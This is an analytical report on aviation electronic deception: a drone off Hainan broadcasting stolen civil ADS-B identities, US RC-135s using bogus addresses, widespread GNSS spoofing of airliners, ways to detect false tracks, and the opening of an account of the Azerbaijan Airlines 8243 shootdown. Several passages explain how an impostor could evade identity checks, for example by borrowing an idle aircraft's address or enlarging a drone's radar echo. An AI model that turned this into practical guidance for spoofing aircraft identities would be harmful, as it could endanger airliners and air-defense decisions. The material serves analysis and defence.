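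An air-defense unit near Hainan cannot receive signals from an aircraft over Belarus, so for this check it has to rely on a worldwide network of receivers like the one that showed the drawing over Mar-a-Lago. Finding the same address in two places also does not show which aircraft is the impostor. An attacker could transmit a real airliner's address from somewhere else to cast suspicion on the airliner. The defender would then have to check where each aircraft took off and whether its earlier movements make sense.

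If the aircraft assigned the address is parked with its transponder off, it sends no message to conflict with the impostor's. An impostor can find an idle aircraft on the same public websites that a defender would use to expose the disguise. A jet in long-term storage would have been a better choice in this respect than Rada's busy freighter.

The check does not work when the address belongs to no aircraft, because there is no real aircraft to appear elsewhere. The defender can instead look up whether any country has assigned the address, but public databases can omit newly registered aircraft and government aircraft whose operators want privacy. A missing entry is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the address is false.

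### Comparing the aircraft with its claimed type

A false address also implies a type of aircraft, which the defender can check against the track's movements on radar. In November 2025 Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, described a track near Hainan that carried the identity of the RAF Typhoon ZK334 and a call sign given as YILO2400. Its speed and altitude were consistent with a surveillance drone, and it made none of a fighter's steep climbs or sharp turns. The track ended on Hainan.

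The missing turns are weak evidence, since a fighter pilot can fly gently. Speed is more useful because every airplane has a minimum. Lift depends on the density of the air and the square of the speed. At 6,000 meters the air is about 54% as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft needs to fly faster there by a factor of

1 ÷ √0.54 ≈ 1.36

A large jet that approaches a runway at 250 km/h would need to fly at about 340 km/h at 6,000 meters to keep the same margin above its stalling speed. An aircraft that identifies itself as an Il-62 but circles at that height all afternoon at 250 km/h is almost certainly something else. The Wing Loong 2, which has a top speed of around 370 km/h, could easily fly that slowly. Radar measures speed over the ground, so a strong headwind could make a jet look slow on one leg of a star-shaped course, but the same wind would be a tailwind on another leg.

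The flight pattern is another clue. A freighter normally flies from one airport to another, while a surveillance aircraft goes back and forth over an area. Four analysts told Reuters that the Hainan flights looked like those of large military drones on surveillance. But airliners also circle while waiting to land or burning off fuel after a fault, so the defender may have to watch for an hour before the pattern helps much in telling them apart.

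The strength of the radar echo helps to estimate size. It is proportional to

σ ÷ R⁴

where R is the distance and σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how large the aircraft appears to the radar. Because the radar measures R, it can estimate σ. An Il-62 has a wingspan of 43 meters and should usually return a much stronger echo than the drone. The echo can vary more than tenfold as an aircraft turns, though, so the estimate needs many sweeps. An operator can also fit a small drone with reflectors that enlarge its echo, as air forces do with target drones.

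Suppose that the airliner's radar cross-section is 16 times the drone's. Because of the fourth power in this formula, a radar that can detect the airliner at 320 km will detect the drone only within 160 km. Between those distances, the defender may receive ADS-B messages from an apparent Il-62 and see no echo, as with an injected aircraft. A system that deletes ADS-B reports without a matching echo would also delete those from a real military drone.

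All these comparisons are harder when the false identity belongs to a similar aircraft. The PC-12 has a wingspan of about 16 meters and flies slowly enough to pass for a drone, and some air forces use it for surveillance. It is by far the best match for a Wing Loong 2 among the identities that Reuters lists. It is also the most recent, but one flight in northwest China is not enough to show that the operators were improving their choices.

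### Whether the flights were a rehearsal for Taiwan

Alexander Neill, a security analyst at Hawaii's Pacific Forum, thinks the routes were rehearsals for an operation over Taiwan. Laid over a map of the island, the 23 paths pass many places of military interest, especially around Taipei and along the southern coast, and their eastern ends come close to Japanese and American bases in Okinawa.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Someone has to choose where to place the paths on the map, and almost any placement of 23 long flights full of turns will pass near many bases on a heavily defended island. A better test would compare the overlay with thousands of other positions and angles, but Reuters reports no such comparison. A more ordinary explanation is that the drone was watching naval traffic. Its routes covered waters near China's submarine bases on Hainan and led toward the Bashi Channel,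 through which Chinese warships reach the Pacific.

Surveillance does not explain the false addresses, however. Chinese military drones generally transmit neither a call sign nor an address, so someone chose to make this one visible. Concealment is an odd explanation for the British fighter's identity, which would attract attention off Hainan. Lewis calls the flights "a kind of deception trial". Allison also considered a test of false identities, along with a wrongly configured transponder and an attempt to hide which drones were training. A trial best fits the repeated changes of address, but whether Taiwan was its intended setting remains a guess.

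Taiwan's forces can recognize this type of drone under at least some conditions. Kadidal (2023) reported that the island's defense ministry had recorded a Wing Loong 2 on October 3, 2023, in its air defense identification zone, where it asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. The ministry's methods are not public, so the report doesn't show how it would deal with a drone broadcasting a cargo plane's identity.

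### The accusations against American aircraft in 2020

China had earlier accused the United States of the same practice. On September 16, 2020, Wang Wenbin, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said that American reconnaissance aircraft had electronically impersonated other countries' civil aircraft over the South China Sea more than a hundred times that year. Wang described the data as incomplete and did not list the incidents.

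The published evidence came from the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a think tank in Beijing. Its *Confirmed, US Surveillance Aircraft Masked as Malaysian Planes to Spy on China* (2020) describes three flights by RC-135s, four-engined US Air Force jets that collect radio and radar signals. On September 8, an RC-135W left Kadena air base in Japan with an American military address. An aircraft with the Malaysian address 750548 later appeared on the same route and patrolled between Hainan and the Paracels. The next day, an RC-135S stopped transmitting after leaving Kadena, and an aircraft with another Malaysian address then circled over the Yellow Sea for six hours.

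The flight of September 10 is easier to attribute. An aircraft broadcasting a third Malaysian address came within 60 nautical miles of Guangdong, then switched to the address assigned to an RC-135 as it left the South China Sea. Steffan Watkins, an independent researcher in Canada, agreed with the think tank's findings after checking them against several flight databases and amateur photographs.

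The practice was therefore real, but the ministry's total is doubtful. SCSPI's *60 Sorties of US Surveillance Planes Flew "Upwind" to Spy on China in September* (2020) counts six cases that month: three using Malaysian addresses, one using a Philippine address and two using addresses not assigned to any country. The ministry's total averages about 12 a month for the South China Sea alone. Chinese military sensors may have recorded flights that volunteers' receivers missed, but nobody outside the government can check whether they did.

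The word "impersonate" is also too strong, because SCSPI itself writes that the imitated aircraft usually do not exist. Most of the American cases therefore differ from the Hainan flights, in which the drone used the address of a working freighter. The duplicate-address check would not have detected those American cases.

Robert Hopkins, a former RC-135 commander, confirmed the practice in The Aviationist's *Yes, U.S. RC-135s Have Used Bogus Hex Codes To Transmit A False Identity* (2020) but said that the addresses were random. Hopkins knew of one that had happened to fall in Malaysia's range. SCSPI's count makes this hard to accept if "random" means drawn from all possible addresses. Malaysia has 32,768 of the 16.8 million, or one in 512. The chance of getting at least three Malaysian addresses in six draws is about

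20 × (1/512)³ ≈ 1 in 6.7 million

where 20 is the number of ways to choose three flights out of six. The Philippine range comes directly after Malaysia's, and every address in both begins with 75. Someone may have fixed those two digits and let the rest vary. In July 2019 a plane-spotter had recorded an RC-135W over the Persian Gulf with the address 730000, the first in Iran's range. The addresses may have been random within a region, which would still support Hopkins's point that the crews were not copying particular airliners.

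The US government neither confirmed nor denied the practice. *How U.S. Spy Flights Against China Undermine the International Order* (Valencia, 2020) reports that General Kenneth Wilsbach, then head of Pacific Air Forces, objected to the term "spoofing", according to Asia Times, and said "we were following the rules that day". In *Truth to Power through Execution*, Adams, an RC-135 instructor pilot, complains that the Defense Department never gave an official explanation and so left the Chinese account unanswered.

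Malaysia had not responded to the accusation when Liu reported it in *US spy planes posing as airliners 'serious threat' in South China Sea*. After an RC-135S used one of the Philippines' addresses over the Yellow Sea on September 22, the country's national security adviser, Hermogenes Esperon, asked the US Embassy for an explanation. The tracking service Aircraft Spots also recorded the flight, according to Rappler. Inquirer's *US spy plane disguising as PH aircraft near China could be test of Beijing reaction* (2020) quotes Esperon suggesting that the pilots wanted to see how China would react.

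Hopkins saw no operational advantage in the false addresses and thought someone wanted to confuse amateur trackers. SCSPI disagrees. The RC-135 closely resembles the Boeing 707 airliner, so its speed and radar echo are plausible for an airliner. Comparing these with the claimed aircraft type, which exposes a drone posing as an Il-62, is therefore much less effective. But a large jet with no transponder signal immediately looks abnormal. Valencia, who thinks international law should forbid the practice if it does not already, adds that Chinese units would probably stop transmitting if they recognized a spy plane. A false civil address might keep them transmitting long enough for the RC-135 to record them.

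Valencia's argument is plausible because it requires only a brief mistake by a radar or radio crew. But an aircraft that leaves Kadena and patrols for hours off Hainan does not fly like an airliner, and SCSPI recognized it from public data. Chinese forces had more information than SCSPI because they had their own radars. No public evidence shows that any Chinese crew kept transmitting because of a false address.

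### The jet from Rome to Tehran

A business jet left Rome's Ciampino airport early on November 3, 2026, landed at Tehran's Mehrabad airport about three hours and 20 minutes later, and stayed for around eight hours. *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran Puts Aircraft Tracking Deception in the Spotlight* (Cenciotti, 2026) reports that the jet transmitted the address 300AB4 and the call sign ICVMN. The address is in Italy's range, and the call sign looks like an Italian registration, I-CVMN. Searches of public databases found no aircraft that had used either before that day.

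Unlike the drone's, this aircraft's call sign and address were consistent with each other. No other aircraft could appear under the same address, and the business jet flew as business jets normally do. The only unusual thing was that the aircraft had no history.

That does not prove the identity false. ItaMilRadar (2025), an Italian site that tracks military flights, had encountered a similar case in January 2025, when a jet brought the journalist Cecilia Sala home from Tehran. Its address, 30098B, was in no public database either, and the site could not determine whether it was genuine. The flight plan gave Naples as the destination, but the aircraft landed in Rome. The operator supplies both the flight plan and the address, so a match between them is weak evidence that the address is genuine when a government wants to hide a flight.

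Iranian officials almost certainly knew about the 2026 flight, since the jet landed at an airport in the capital and stayed all morning. Only the people who followed it online were left guessing. Gooya News (2026), a Persian-language site, reports that an Italian newspaper asked why a flight probably meant to be secret became public so easily.

### Deceiving the public, controllers and weapons

All three practices can mislead the public, at least for a time. A website user who searches for American military aircraft by the prefix AE will miss an RC-135 with a Malaysian address. SCSPI acknowledges that its monthly totals are too low partly for this reason. Dedicated trackers are harder to fool, and an unusual address can draw their attention to a flight they might otherwise have ignored.

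The false identity affects air traffic controllers less, because they still receive the drone's correct position and altitude, which they need to keep other aircraft away from it. Adams makes the same point about the RC-135. The diplomats and analysts who spoke to Reuters thought the drone was unlikely to fully deceive controllers. Broadcasting the address of a nearby airliner would be more dangerous. Secondary radar uses the address to query one aircraft at a time, so two aircraft with the same address can confuse it, and their collision-avoidance systems may fail to recognize each other.

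None of these cases is known to have made an air-defense weapon hold fire or fire wrongly. The Aviationist argues that air defenses check an aircraft's flight plan, diplomatic clearance and earlier movements rather than relying on what it transmits, and send fighters to look at it if doubts remain. Collin Koh, a researcher in Singapore, said in RSIS's *US-China Tensions* (2020) that in peacetime a country would not use its air defenses before it had clearly confirmed an aircraft's identity. The analysts in the Reuters investigation doubted that the drone would fully deceive military radars.

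Those safeguards take time that a war may not allow. The long delays come from collecting evidence, and faster computers do not shorten them. A radar may need several sweeps to establish that an "Il-62" is too slow to be one, a star-shaped course takes much longer to recognize, and the real Il-62 may not take off until the next day. Neill told Reuters that "even milliseconds count" in highly automated conflict, but that is an exaggeration for this drone, which moves about 7 centimeters in a millisecond at 250 km/h.

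If an operator spends two minutes on each doubtful track, the drone covers about 8 km in that time and a cruise missile at 900 km/h covers 30 km. Twenty drones broadcasting false civil identities would occupy the same operator for 40 minutes. A commander could avoid the delay by having the system set to ignore civil addresses, but the crew would then lose information that helps protect real airliners.

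SCSPI and Valencia both recall the 1983 shootdown of a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 by a Soviet fighter, which killed all 269 people aboard. Soviet forces had mistaken the airliner for an RC-135. That case involved no false address, but a defender who has repeatedly found military aircraft using civil addresses has more reason to doubt the next one, even when it belongs to a real airliner.

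## Airliners reporting false positions over the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Middle East

Unlike the drone off Hainan, which transmitted its true position under a false identity, airliners over the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Middle East have been transmitting false positions under their true identities, and nobody on board intends it. The cause is almost always military GNSS interference near a conflict, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP is an association for people in international flight operations, and 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and other specialists contributed to the report. They found no attack aimed at a civil aircraft. The military units responsible were mostly trying to stop drones, guided weapons or ships.

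### From a jammer to an ADS-B message

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km above the Earth, and their signals are weaker than the background radio noise when they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on a truck can easily overpower them. An antenna 10 meters above the ground has a line of sight to an airliner flying at 11,000 meters up to 445 km away, so the airliner can pick up interference meant for a low-flying drone in another country.

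The military unit often begins by jamming, which makes receivers in range lose the real satellites. It then transmits counterfeit signals a little stronger than the noise, and a receiver searching for satellites finds only those. One state, which OPSGROUP does not name, also jams the frequency that carries an encrypted military signal. Weapons that rely on the encrypted signal then have to fall back on the civil one, which airliners always use and which the same state is counterfeiting.

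An airliner far from the drone then calculates the same false position as the drone does. For each satellite, a receiver measures

measured distance = true distance + c × b

where c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's own clock. The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. Real signals arrive from different directions, and moving the aircraft changes each distance by a different amount. Counterfeit signals from a single antenna all travel the same path. If the aircraft is 220 km from that antenna, every signal arrives 0.7 milliseconds late, and the receiver attributes the shared delay to its clock. The calculated position stays the same. Every aircraft that accepts the signals therefore calculates the same false place at a given moment, whatever its real location or course.

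GPS receivers check their results by leaving out one satellite at a time and testing whether the remaining signals are more consistent without it. This detects a single faulty satellite, but not counterfeit signals that are all consistent with each other.

The receiver sends the false position to the transponder, which puts it into the next ADS-B message. If jamming leaves the receiver without a position, the transponder sends a message type that means "no position information". The address, call sign and barometric altitude remain correct because none of them comes from GPS.

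### Why the crew can have the right position

An airliner also carries an inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track the aircraft's turns and changes of speed from the time it leaves the gate. The system drifts slowly, but it receives no radio signals in flight, so nobody can jam it. The flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route, combines the inertial position with GPS and ground radio beacons. If GPS suddenly places the aircraft 300 km away, the computer can reject GPS and continue with the other sources.

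On most aircraft, the ADS-B transponder takes its position from GPS alone, even when a better position is available elsewhere on board. OPSGROUP reproduces a cockpit photograph from an Airbus A320 near Baghdad in which the flight management computer has the correct position while the GPS receiver gives a false altitude and a ground speed of zero. An aircraft in that state stays on its route while broadcasting a false position.

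*Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a NATO-affiliated conference on cyber conflict, reports that most passenger aircraft have detected spoofing and excluded GPS successfully, and that large deviations from the intended path have been very rare. Smaller aircraft may have only GPS. Many inertial systems built since about 2010 use GPS to correct their drift, so false GPS data can enter them, although they also keep a purely inertial position.

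The position a crew navigates by is usually right, but an air defense cannot count on it. One air traffic control center received 2,021 reports of interference between January and July 2024, and in 382 of these cases the crew needed headings from the controller because the aircraft could no longer navigate on its own. In September 2023, a business jet almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance. OPSGROUP warns that such a mistake could lead to misidentification and, at worst, a shootdown. Radar would then accurately show a civil aircraft in airspace it had no permission to enter.

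### False positions after the interference ends

An aircraft can go on broadcasting bad positions long after it has left the interference. OPSGROUP explains one way in which this could happen:

1. A receiver is tracking satellites 1 to 10 when it flies into an area of spoofing.
2. The counterfeit signals imitate satellites 13 to 20, and the receiver stores false orbits for them, dated several hours ahead.
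3. The aircraft leaves the area, the receiver finds satellites 1 to 10 again, and the position looks normal.
4. An hour or more later, the real satellites 14 to 20 rise above the horizon. The receiver keeps the false orbits because their dates are later than those of the real data.
5. The receiver mixes good measurements with false orbits, and its position becomes steadily worse.

OPSGROUP calls this a worst case, but thinks it explains the jagged track of a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on August 1, 2024. The flight encountered spoofing early on and had tracking problems all the way.

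Felux and colleagues checked how common lasting damage was among 397 transatlantic flights to America that spoofing had affected over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024. When these flights reached oceanic airspace, thousands of kilometers from the transmitter, 10% of them (about 40 aircraft) were still broadcasting severely reduced navigation performance. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that in a sample of about 370,000 flights, recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. An airliner covers 450 km in that time, so a defender who treats an area of interference as a fixed shape on a map will be surprised by some of the aircraft that leave it.

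### How researchers recognize a false position

Researchers measure interference mainly from the ADS-B messages of affected aircraft. The simplest method uses two values in those messages. The Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) describes the position error to expect in normal operation. The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) gives a radius around the reported position that should almost always contain the true position. NIC 7 means a radius of less than about 370 meters, NIC 4 means less than 3.7 km, and NIC 0 means the radius is unknown or more than 37 km.

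Jamming usually lowers both grades. Felux and colleagues divide the map into areas and compare, hour by hour, the flights reporting a NIC below 4 with those reporting a NIC above 6. They prefer NIC to NACp because NIC comes in the same message as the position.

The grades are much less useful against spoofing, because the aircraft's receiver supplies them and treats the counterfeit signals as genuine. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, examined 607 million ADS-B reports from Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. They confirmed 3,065 false positions from a five-week period when authorities were warning pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon, South Korea. More than 99% still had a NIC of at least 7 and a NACp of at least 8, the minimum grades under the US rule for ADS-B, so a system that accepted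 any report with good grades would have accepted nearly all of them.

A better test for spoofing is to calculate how fast the aircraft would have had to fly from one reported position to the next, as in the duplicate-address check. Park and colleagues used a limit of 650 meters per second, more than twice an airliner's normal speed. But this test can give wrong results because the receivers' clocks disagree. An airliner at 250 meters per second moves 125 meters in half a second. If a clock error makes that interval look like a tenth of a second, the calculated speed is 1,250 meters per second and the airliner fails the test.

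Park and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to each aircraft's neighboring reports. They kept a suspicious report only if it lay well off the curve and far from the report before it. Of 54,309 apparent jumps in the warning period, 3,065 remained. Grouping these by place and time gave 250 events that each affected at least two aircraft, compared with none in the four weeks before the warning took effect. An earlier method without the curve check found 56 events before the warning and 47 during it, so most of what it detected was probably timing error. Random faults would be unlikely to match the dates of the warning to pilots so closely, although the warning is not itself a measurement of interference.

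Several aircraft reporting the same false position is strong evidence of spoofing, because a fault in a single receiver cannot produce it. Felux and colleagues count a false position only if several aircraft have reported it. This rule excludes isolated errors, but it would also exclude an attack on one aircraft. They acknowledge this and note that a capable military could spoof a single aircraft and steer it slowly off course, without any jump in its reported position.

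Altitude data from a single aircraft can reveal spoofing. An ADS-B position message normally gives the barometric altitude, which is derived from air pressure, while the velocity message gives the difference between barometric and GPS altitude. That difference normally changes slowly with the weather and the location. Lo, Liu and colleagues show in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025 Detected with Automatic Dependent Surveillance* that it changed abruptly on a Mongolian Airlines Boeing 787 whose reported position was moved to Smolensk by spoofing in December 2023. A single spoofing transmitter gives every receiver the same false altitude, which is unlikely to match the heights of many different aircraft. As far as Lo and colleagues know, none of the public monitoring websites they discuss uses this check yet.

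All these methods look for contradictions in an aircraft's own reports. Aireon instead measures the aircraft's position by multilateration from its satellites, and flags any aircraft whose reported position is more than three nautical miles (5.6 km) from the measured one. PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026), which relies on Aireon's data, describes an aircraft over Myanmar in July 2025 that appeared for about four minutes in airspace controlled from Melbourne, more than 3,000 miles from its real position.

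The same white paper describes how the duplicate-address check that exposed the drone off Hainan can produce a false alarm. An airliner whose receiver alternates between real and counterfeit signals can broadcast two positions far apart within a short time. Surveillance software may then report two aircraft using one address, although there is only one aircraft and its address is genuine. Multilateration can distinguish this from a real duplicate, since all the airliner's messages come from one place.

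### How many flights

Two figures appear often in discussions of GNSS interference: 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, and about 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. Neither originated with ICAO, although *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, a November 2026 EconoTimes article, attributes both to it.

The first figure comes from a presentation by an IATA official to an ICAO regional safety meeting in Doha. The 36,253 events are reports that airlines submitted to IATA, 25,756 of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing (Faqir, 2025, *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*). The second figure is from OPSGROUP, which credits it to the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and SkAI Data Services. They calculated it from ADS-B messages collected by OpenSky, a network of volunteers' receivers. The confusion may have arisen because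 ICAO's website carries copies of both documents. An earlier ICAO paper also took its count of 37,770 GPS losses in the Middle East region in 2023 from IATA's data.

| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 36,253 | January 2023 to September 2024 | Jamming and spoofing that airlines reported to IATA |
| 998,073 | January 2023 to September 2024 | GPS losses in the flight data that airlines share with IATA |
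| About 41,000 | July 15 to August 15, 2024 | Flights with signs of spoofing in their ADS-B messages |

The ADS-B analysis found about four times as many spoofed flights in one month as airlines had reported to IATA in 21 months. Faqir's figures show a similar gap for lost signals, with airlines reporting 0.77 interference events per 1,000 flights and aircraft recording 79.85 GPS losses per 1,000. The two sets cover different flights, and some losses have causes other than interference, but crews evidently report only a small part of the interference that occurs. The higher counts matter more for air defense because a false position appears on its screens whether or not the crew reports it.

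The 41,000 flights amount to about 1,300 a day. Felux and colleagues report a similar number, but their study is not independent confirmation, because several of them belong to the same Zurich university and company. It covers January 1 to December 12, 2024, and uses more than 7,000 receivers. The number of spoofed flights was 1,000 to 1,500 a day from about May, then fell below 500 around September. They attribute the decline mainly to the Black Sea and the Middle East, where a transmitter that had run almost all day in the summer began to run only for short periods. The amount of interference in a region can therefore depend on a few transmitters and how their crews use them.

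Some later sources misreport these numbers. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, cites OPSGROUP for a figure of more than 3,000 jamming and spoofing incidents a day in August 2024, but OPSGROUP's own report gives about 1,500 spoofed flights a day.

IATA's more recent worldwide figures count GPS signal losses, with 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These rates are well below the one in Faqir's presentation, though both come from the same IATA program and the years overlap. Neither document includes an explanation for the difference, so the trend within each is more reliable than a comparison between them. Counting losses can also miss spoofing, since a spoofed receiver still has a position. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

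Despite the near-standstill in 2025, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations Leading to Communication / Navigation* (2026), a safety bulletin from July, reports that interference has become more intense, more sophisticated and more severe in its effects. It lists the southern and eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic as affected areas. The bulletin gives no counts, and IATA's figures end in December 2025, so neither measures how many airliners lost their positions over the Gulf during the 2026 Iran war.

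### Kaliningrad and Smolensk

Kaliningrad is a Russian territory on the Baltic between Poland and Lithuania. Occasional jamming began there in 2022 or 2023 and later became regular. Lo and colleagues date the start of regular spoofing to about November 9, 2024. Felux and colleagues found more than 3,000 affected flights in the following month's data, with up to 150 on December 30. Aircraft over Poland, Lithuania, Finland and Belarus reported positions inside Kaliningrad.

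Some aircraft falsely appear to stop at a single point. On March 9, 2025, a Qatar Airways Airbus A350 appeared to fly three quarters of a circle and then straight north, a path that Lo and colleagues think may imitate the last turn before a landing. On the same day, jamming caused a small Embraer jet to lose its position. Its reported position then appeared in Kaliningrad, disappeared again and returned to the jet's real route. FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, meanwhile tracked the jet by multilateration.

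Felux and colleagues also estimated the transmitter's location, using 284 aircraft flying between 35,000 and 40,000 feet. They marked each aircraft's last good position before its reported position jumped, then fitted a circle to the marks. The circle was centered in Kaliningrad and had a radius of 220 km. The center is credible as a rough location, but the method assumes a single transmitter that reaches equally far in all directions. Lo and colleagues found that some of the false patterns affected aircraft mainly in one direction, which suggests either several antennas or one that the operators adjust. Jamming also often precedes the false positions, so an aircraft's last good position may show where the jamming began. The method allows up to five minutes between the last good position and the first false one, during which an airliner flies 75 km.

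A monitoring station at sea level in Gdynia, Poland, about 90 km from Kaliningrad, normally receives none of this interference because the source is below the horizon. When unusual weather bends the radio waves far enough, the station detects jamming but no spoofing. The jamming covers two GPS frequencies and the European, Russian and Chinese satellite systems. Airliners currently use only one of those GPS frequencies for ADS-B, and adding the other would not have solved the problem here.

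In 2024, spoofed aircraft over Latvia, Lithuania and southern Finland usually appeared to be circling Smolensk, a city in western Russia near Belarus. Lo and colleagues give the speed of the circles as about 200 knots (370 km/h) in one part of their paper and about 200 km/h in another. Both speeds are much too slow for an airliner in cruise, so the method of detection works with either. They compare 200 km/h with the 185 km/h cruising speed of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone, and conclude that the circles are meant for drones of that kind or for cruise missiles. A speed of 370 km/h would weaken that argument, since it is twice the Shahed's. The paper does not contain enough data to settle which figure is right.

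The comparison is more persuasive across several regions. The circles in Russia are between 2 and 11 km across. Near the border between India and Pakistan, most are about 300 meters across, with a speed of about 110 km/h. In Myanmar they range from 60 to 400 meters, and the largest have a speed of about 70 km/h. Lo and colleagues suggest that the operators in Myanmar are targeting small commercial drones, which the junta's opponents use. None of these inferences comes from the transmitters' operators.

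### Crimea, Beirut and Cairo

Over the Black Sea, spoofing has made airliners appear to approach airports in Crimea. OPSGROUP gives Simferopol as the usual false position for aircraft off the northern coast of Turkey and over eastern Bulgaria and Romania, most of them flying between Europe and Asia. The spoofing there began in March 2024. In August, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig that its navy said Russian forces were using for GPS spoofing. OPSGROUP believes the spoofing was aimed mainly at ships. Fewer flights were affected after the strike, but transmitters elsewhere kept spoofing signals.

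A false approach is harder to recognize than a false circle because its path and speed can both match those of an airliner about to land. A system that checks only whether each new position is plausible will accept everything after the first jump. But the barometric altitude still reflects the real flight, so an airliner that appears to be lining up with a runway while reporting a pressure altitude of 11,000 meters is not landing there.

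The eastern Mediterranean had the most spoofed flights in OPSGROUP's figures. Between July 15 and August 15, 2024, the airspace around Cyprus had 5,655, Tel Aviv's had 3,228 and Cairo's had 2,375. Ankara's airspace, which covers part of the Black Sea, had 1,195. These regional figures include only 17,000 of the 41,000 spoofed flights, because jamming had hidden the positions of the rest when the spoofing began. Spoofing more often follows jamming over the Black Sea, so the comparison probably understates spoofing there.

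For most of the summer, airliners near Cyprus falsely reported that they were at Beirut airport. On August 24, the usual false position changed to Amman in Jordan. Aircraft near Egypt appeared at Beirut, Tel Aviv, Cairo or Amman. If an air defense had kept a list of known false positions and ignored any airliner that suddenly appeared at one of them, the list would have been out of date overnight and would have hidden real traffic at four working airports.

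### Places with little or no data

Maps of the interference depend on airliners flying through it and on receivers picking up their transmissions. Russia has few volunteer-run receivers, and few foreign airliners now fly over it. Lo and colleagues could not tell whether some of the patterns there changed gradually or whether someone had switched the interference off and on again. Much of Africa has no coverage, and receivers on land cannot pick up aircraft far out over an ocean.

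Aireon's satellites fill many of the gaps in reception, though Felux and colleagues consider satellite receivers less sensitive and their updates less frequent. Satellites cannot help where no airliners fly, as in Ukraine's closed airspace. Near the border between India and Pakistan, daily detections of spoofing stopped for a time in late April and early May 2025, during air combat between the two countries. Lo and colleagues think that the spoofing continued but the airliners had left. They add that this gap matters little for civil aviation, because no civil aircraft are there. It matters more for air defense, because the missing data are from the places and days in which crews were most likely to fire.

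Satellites can also detect GPS interference without data from airliners. In *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations*, Shin and Son (2026) detected interference over the Middle East using eight NASA weather satellites that receive GPS signals reflected from the Earth's surface. Interference raises the background noise in those measurements. Terrain can also raise it, so Shin and Son kept a detection only if it lasted ten seconds or a second satellite recorded it at the same time. The satellites stay within 35 degrees of the equator, so they can't cover the Baltic or the Black Sea. The method also can't show which false position an airliner would have reported.

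### What one air-defense unit would see

Suppose an air-defense unit's radar is tracking 30 airliners when interference begins. Eight stop reporting ADS-B positions, twelve report positions that jump to one point 200 km away and circle there together, and the other ten continue normally. A mixture like this is realistic because receivers differ. In one event near Seoul in January 2026, Park and colleagues found false positions on only 6 of the 14 aircraft passing through.

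The radar still shows 30 echoes moving along their routes. If the computer matches echoes to ADS-B reports by position, 20 of them lose their identities, and 12 identified aircraft appear to be circling where there are no echoes. If it matches by address, it may shift 12 tracks toward the false point. Secondary radar can restore the correct picture, which is one reason EASA tells air traffic control providers to make sure their surveillance can withstand GNSS interference.

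A unit without secondary radar can still compare the number of radar echoes with the number of ADS-B identities. It had 30 of each before the interference and has 30 of each afterwards. If somebody had injected twelve false aircraft, there would be 30 echoes and 42 identities, and no echo would have lost its label. A silent intruder would have produced 31 echoes and 30 identities. The comparison is reliable only while the radar covers the whole area and the unit keeps track of aircraft entering and leaving.

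Each of the 20 echoes continues from where an identified airliner was a moment earlier, so the computer can also carry the old label forward and mark it as unconfirmed. This method fails for an aircraft that was already blank when it came into range. It is also risky if two echoes cross, because the computer may swap their labels. An intruder that flies close to an airliner could acquire the airliner's identity this way.

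An attacker can benefit from interference that someone else causes. An aircraft without a valid ADS-B position normally attracts attention, but not when 20 others also lack one. Mistaking an airliner for an intruder is the more dangerous error for the airliners. If an air defense crew has learned to treat a missing or inconsistent position as a sign of an intruder, interference can make 20 airliners look suspicious at once. This may happen while real drones are approaching, as they were around Grozny when a missile hit Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 in December 2024. The transmitter may belong to the defender's own side, in which case the unit that fires and the unit that corrupts the airliners' positions could be a few kilometers apart and trying to stop the same drone.

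## The shooting down of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On December 25, 2024, a Russian air-defense missile damaged Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 as it flew from Baku to Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya. The aircraft, an Embraer 190 with 67 people on board, crossed the Caspian Sea with almost no working controls and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38. Russian forces were jamming GPS around Grozny to stop Ukrainian drones, and the airliner had been without a valid GPS position for 48 minutes when the missile exploded. Some satellite-navigation specialists therefore blame the jamming for the shootdown.

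### The flight, minute by minute

The times below are in UTC. Grozny was three hours ahead, Baku four and Aktau five. Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* supplies the ADS-B data and a summary of the flight recorder data. Most of the radio calls come from the preliminary report that Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport published in February 2025.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
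| 03:55 | The flight takes off from Baku |
| 04:25 | Its ADS-B messages stop giving a position |
| 04:26:13 | The crew reports that it has lost both GPS receivers |
| 04:37–04:40 | The messages give false positions |
| 04:37:04 | Grozny tower tells the crew that it has identified the aircraft |
| 04:40–05:03 | Flightradar24 receives nothing |
| 04:53:19 | The crew breaks off its first approach |
| 05:02:24 | The tower says it cannot see the aircraft on its display |
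| 05:04–05:13 | Flightradar24 again receives nothing, after a minute of data |
| 05:07:01 | The tower gives the aircraft's bearing and distance again |
| 05:11:42 | The crew breaks off its second approach and decides to return to Baku |
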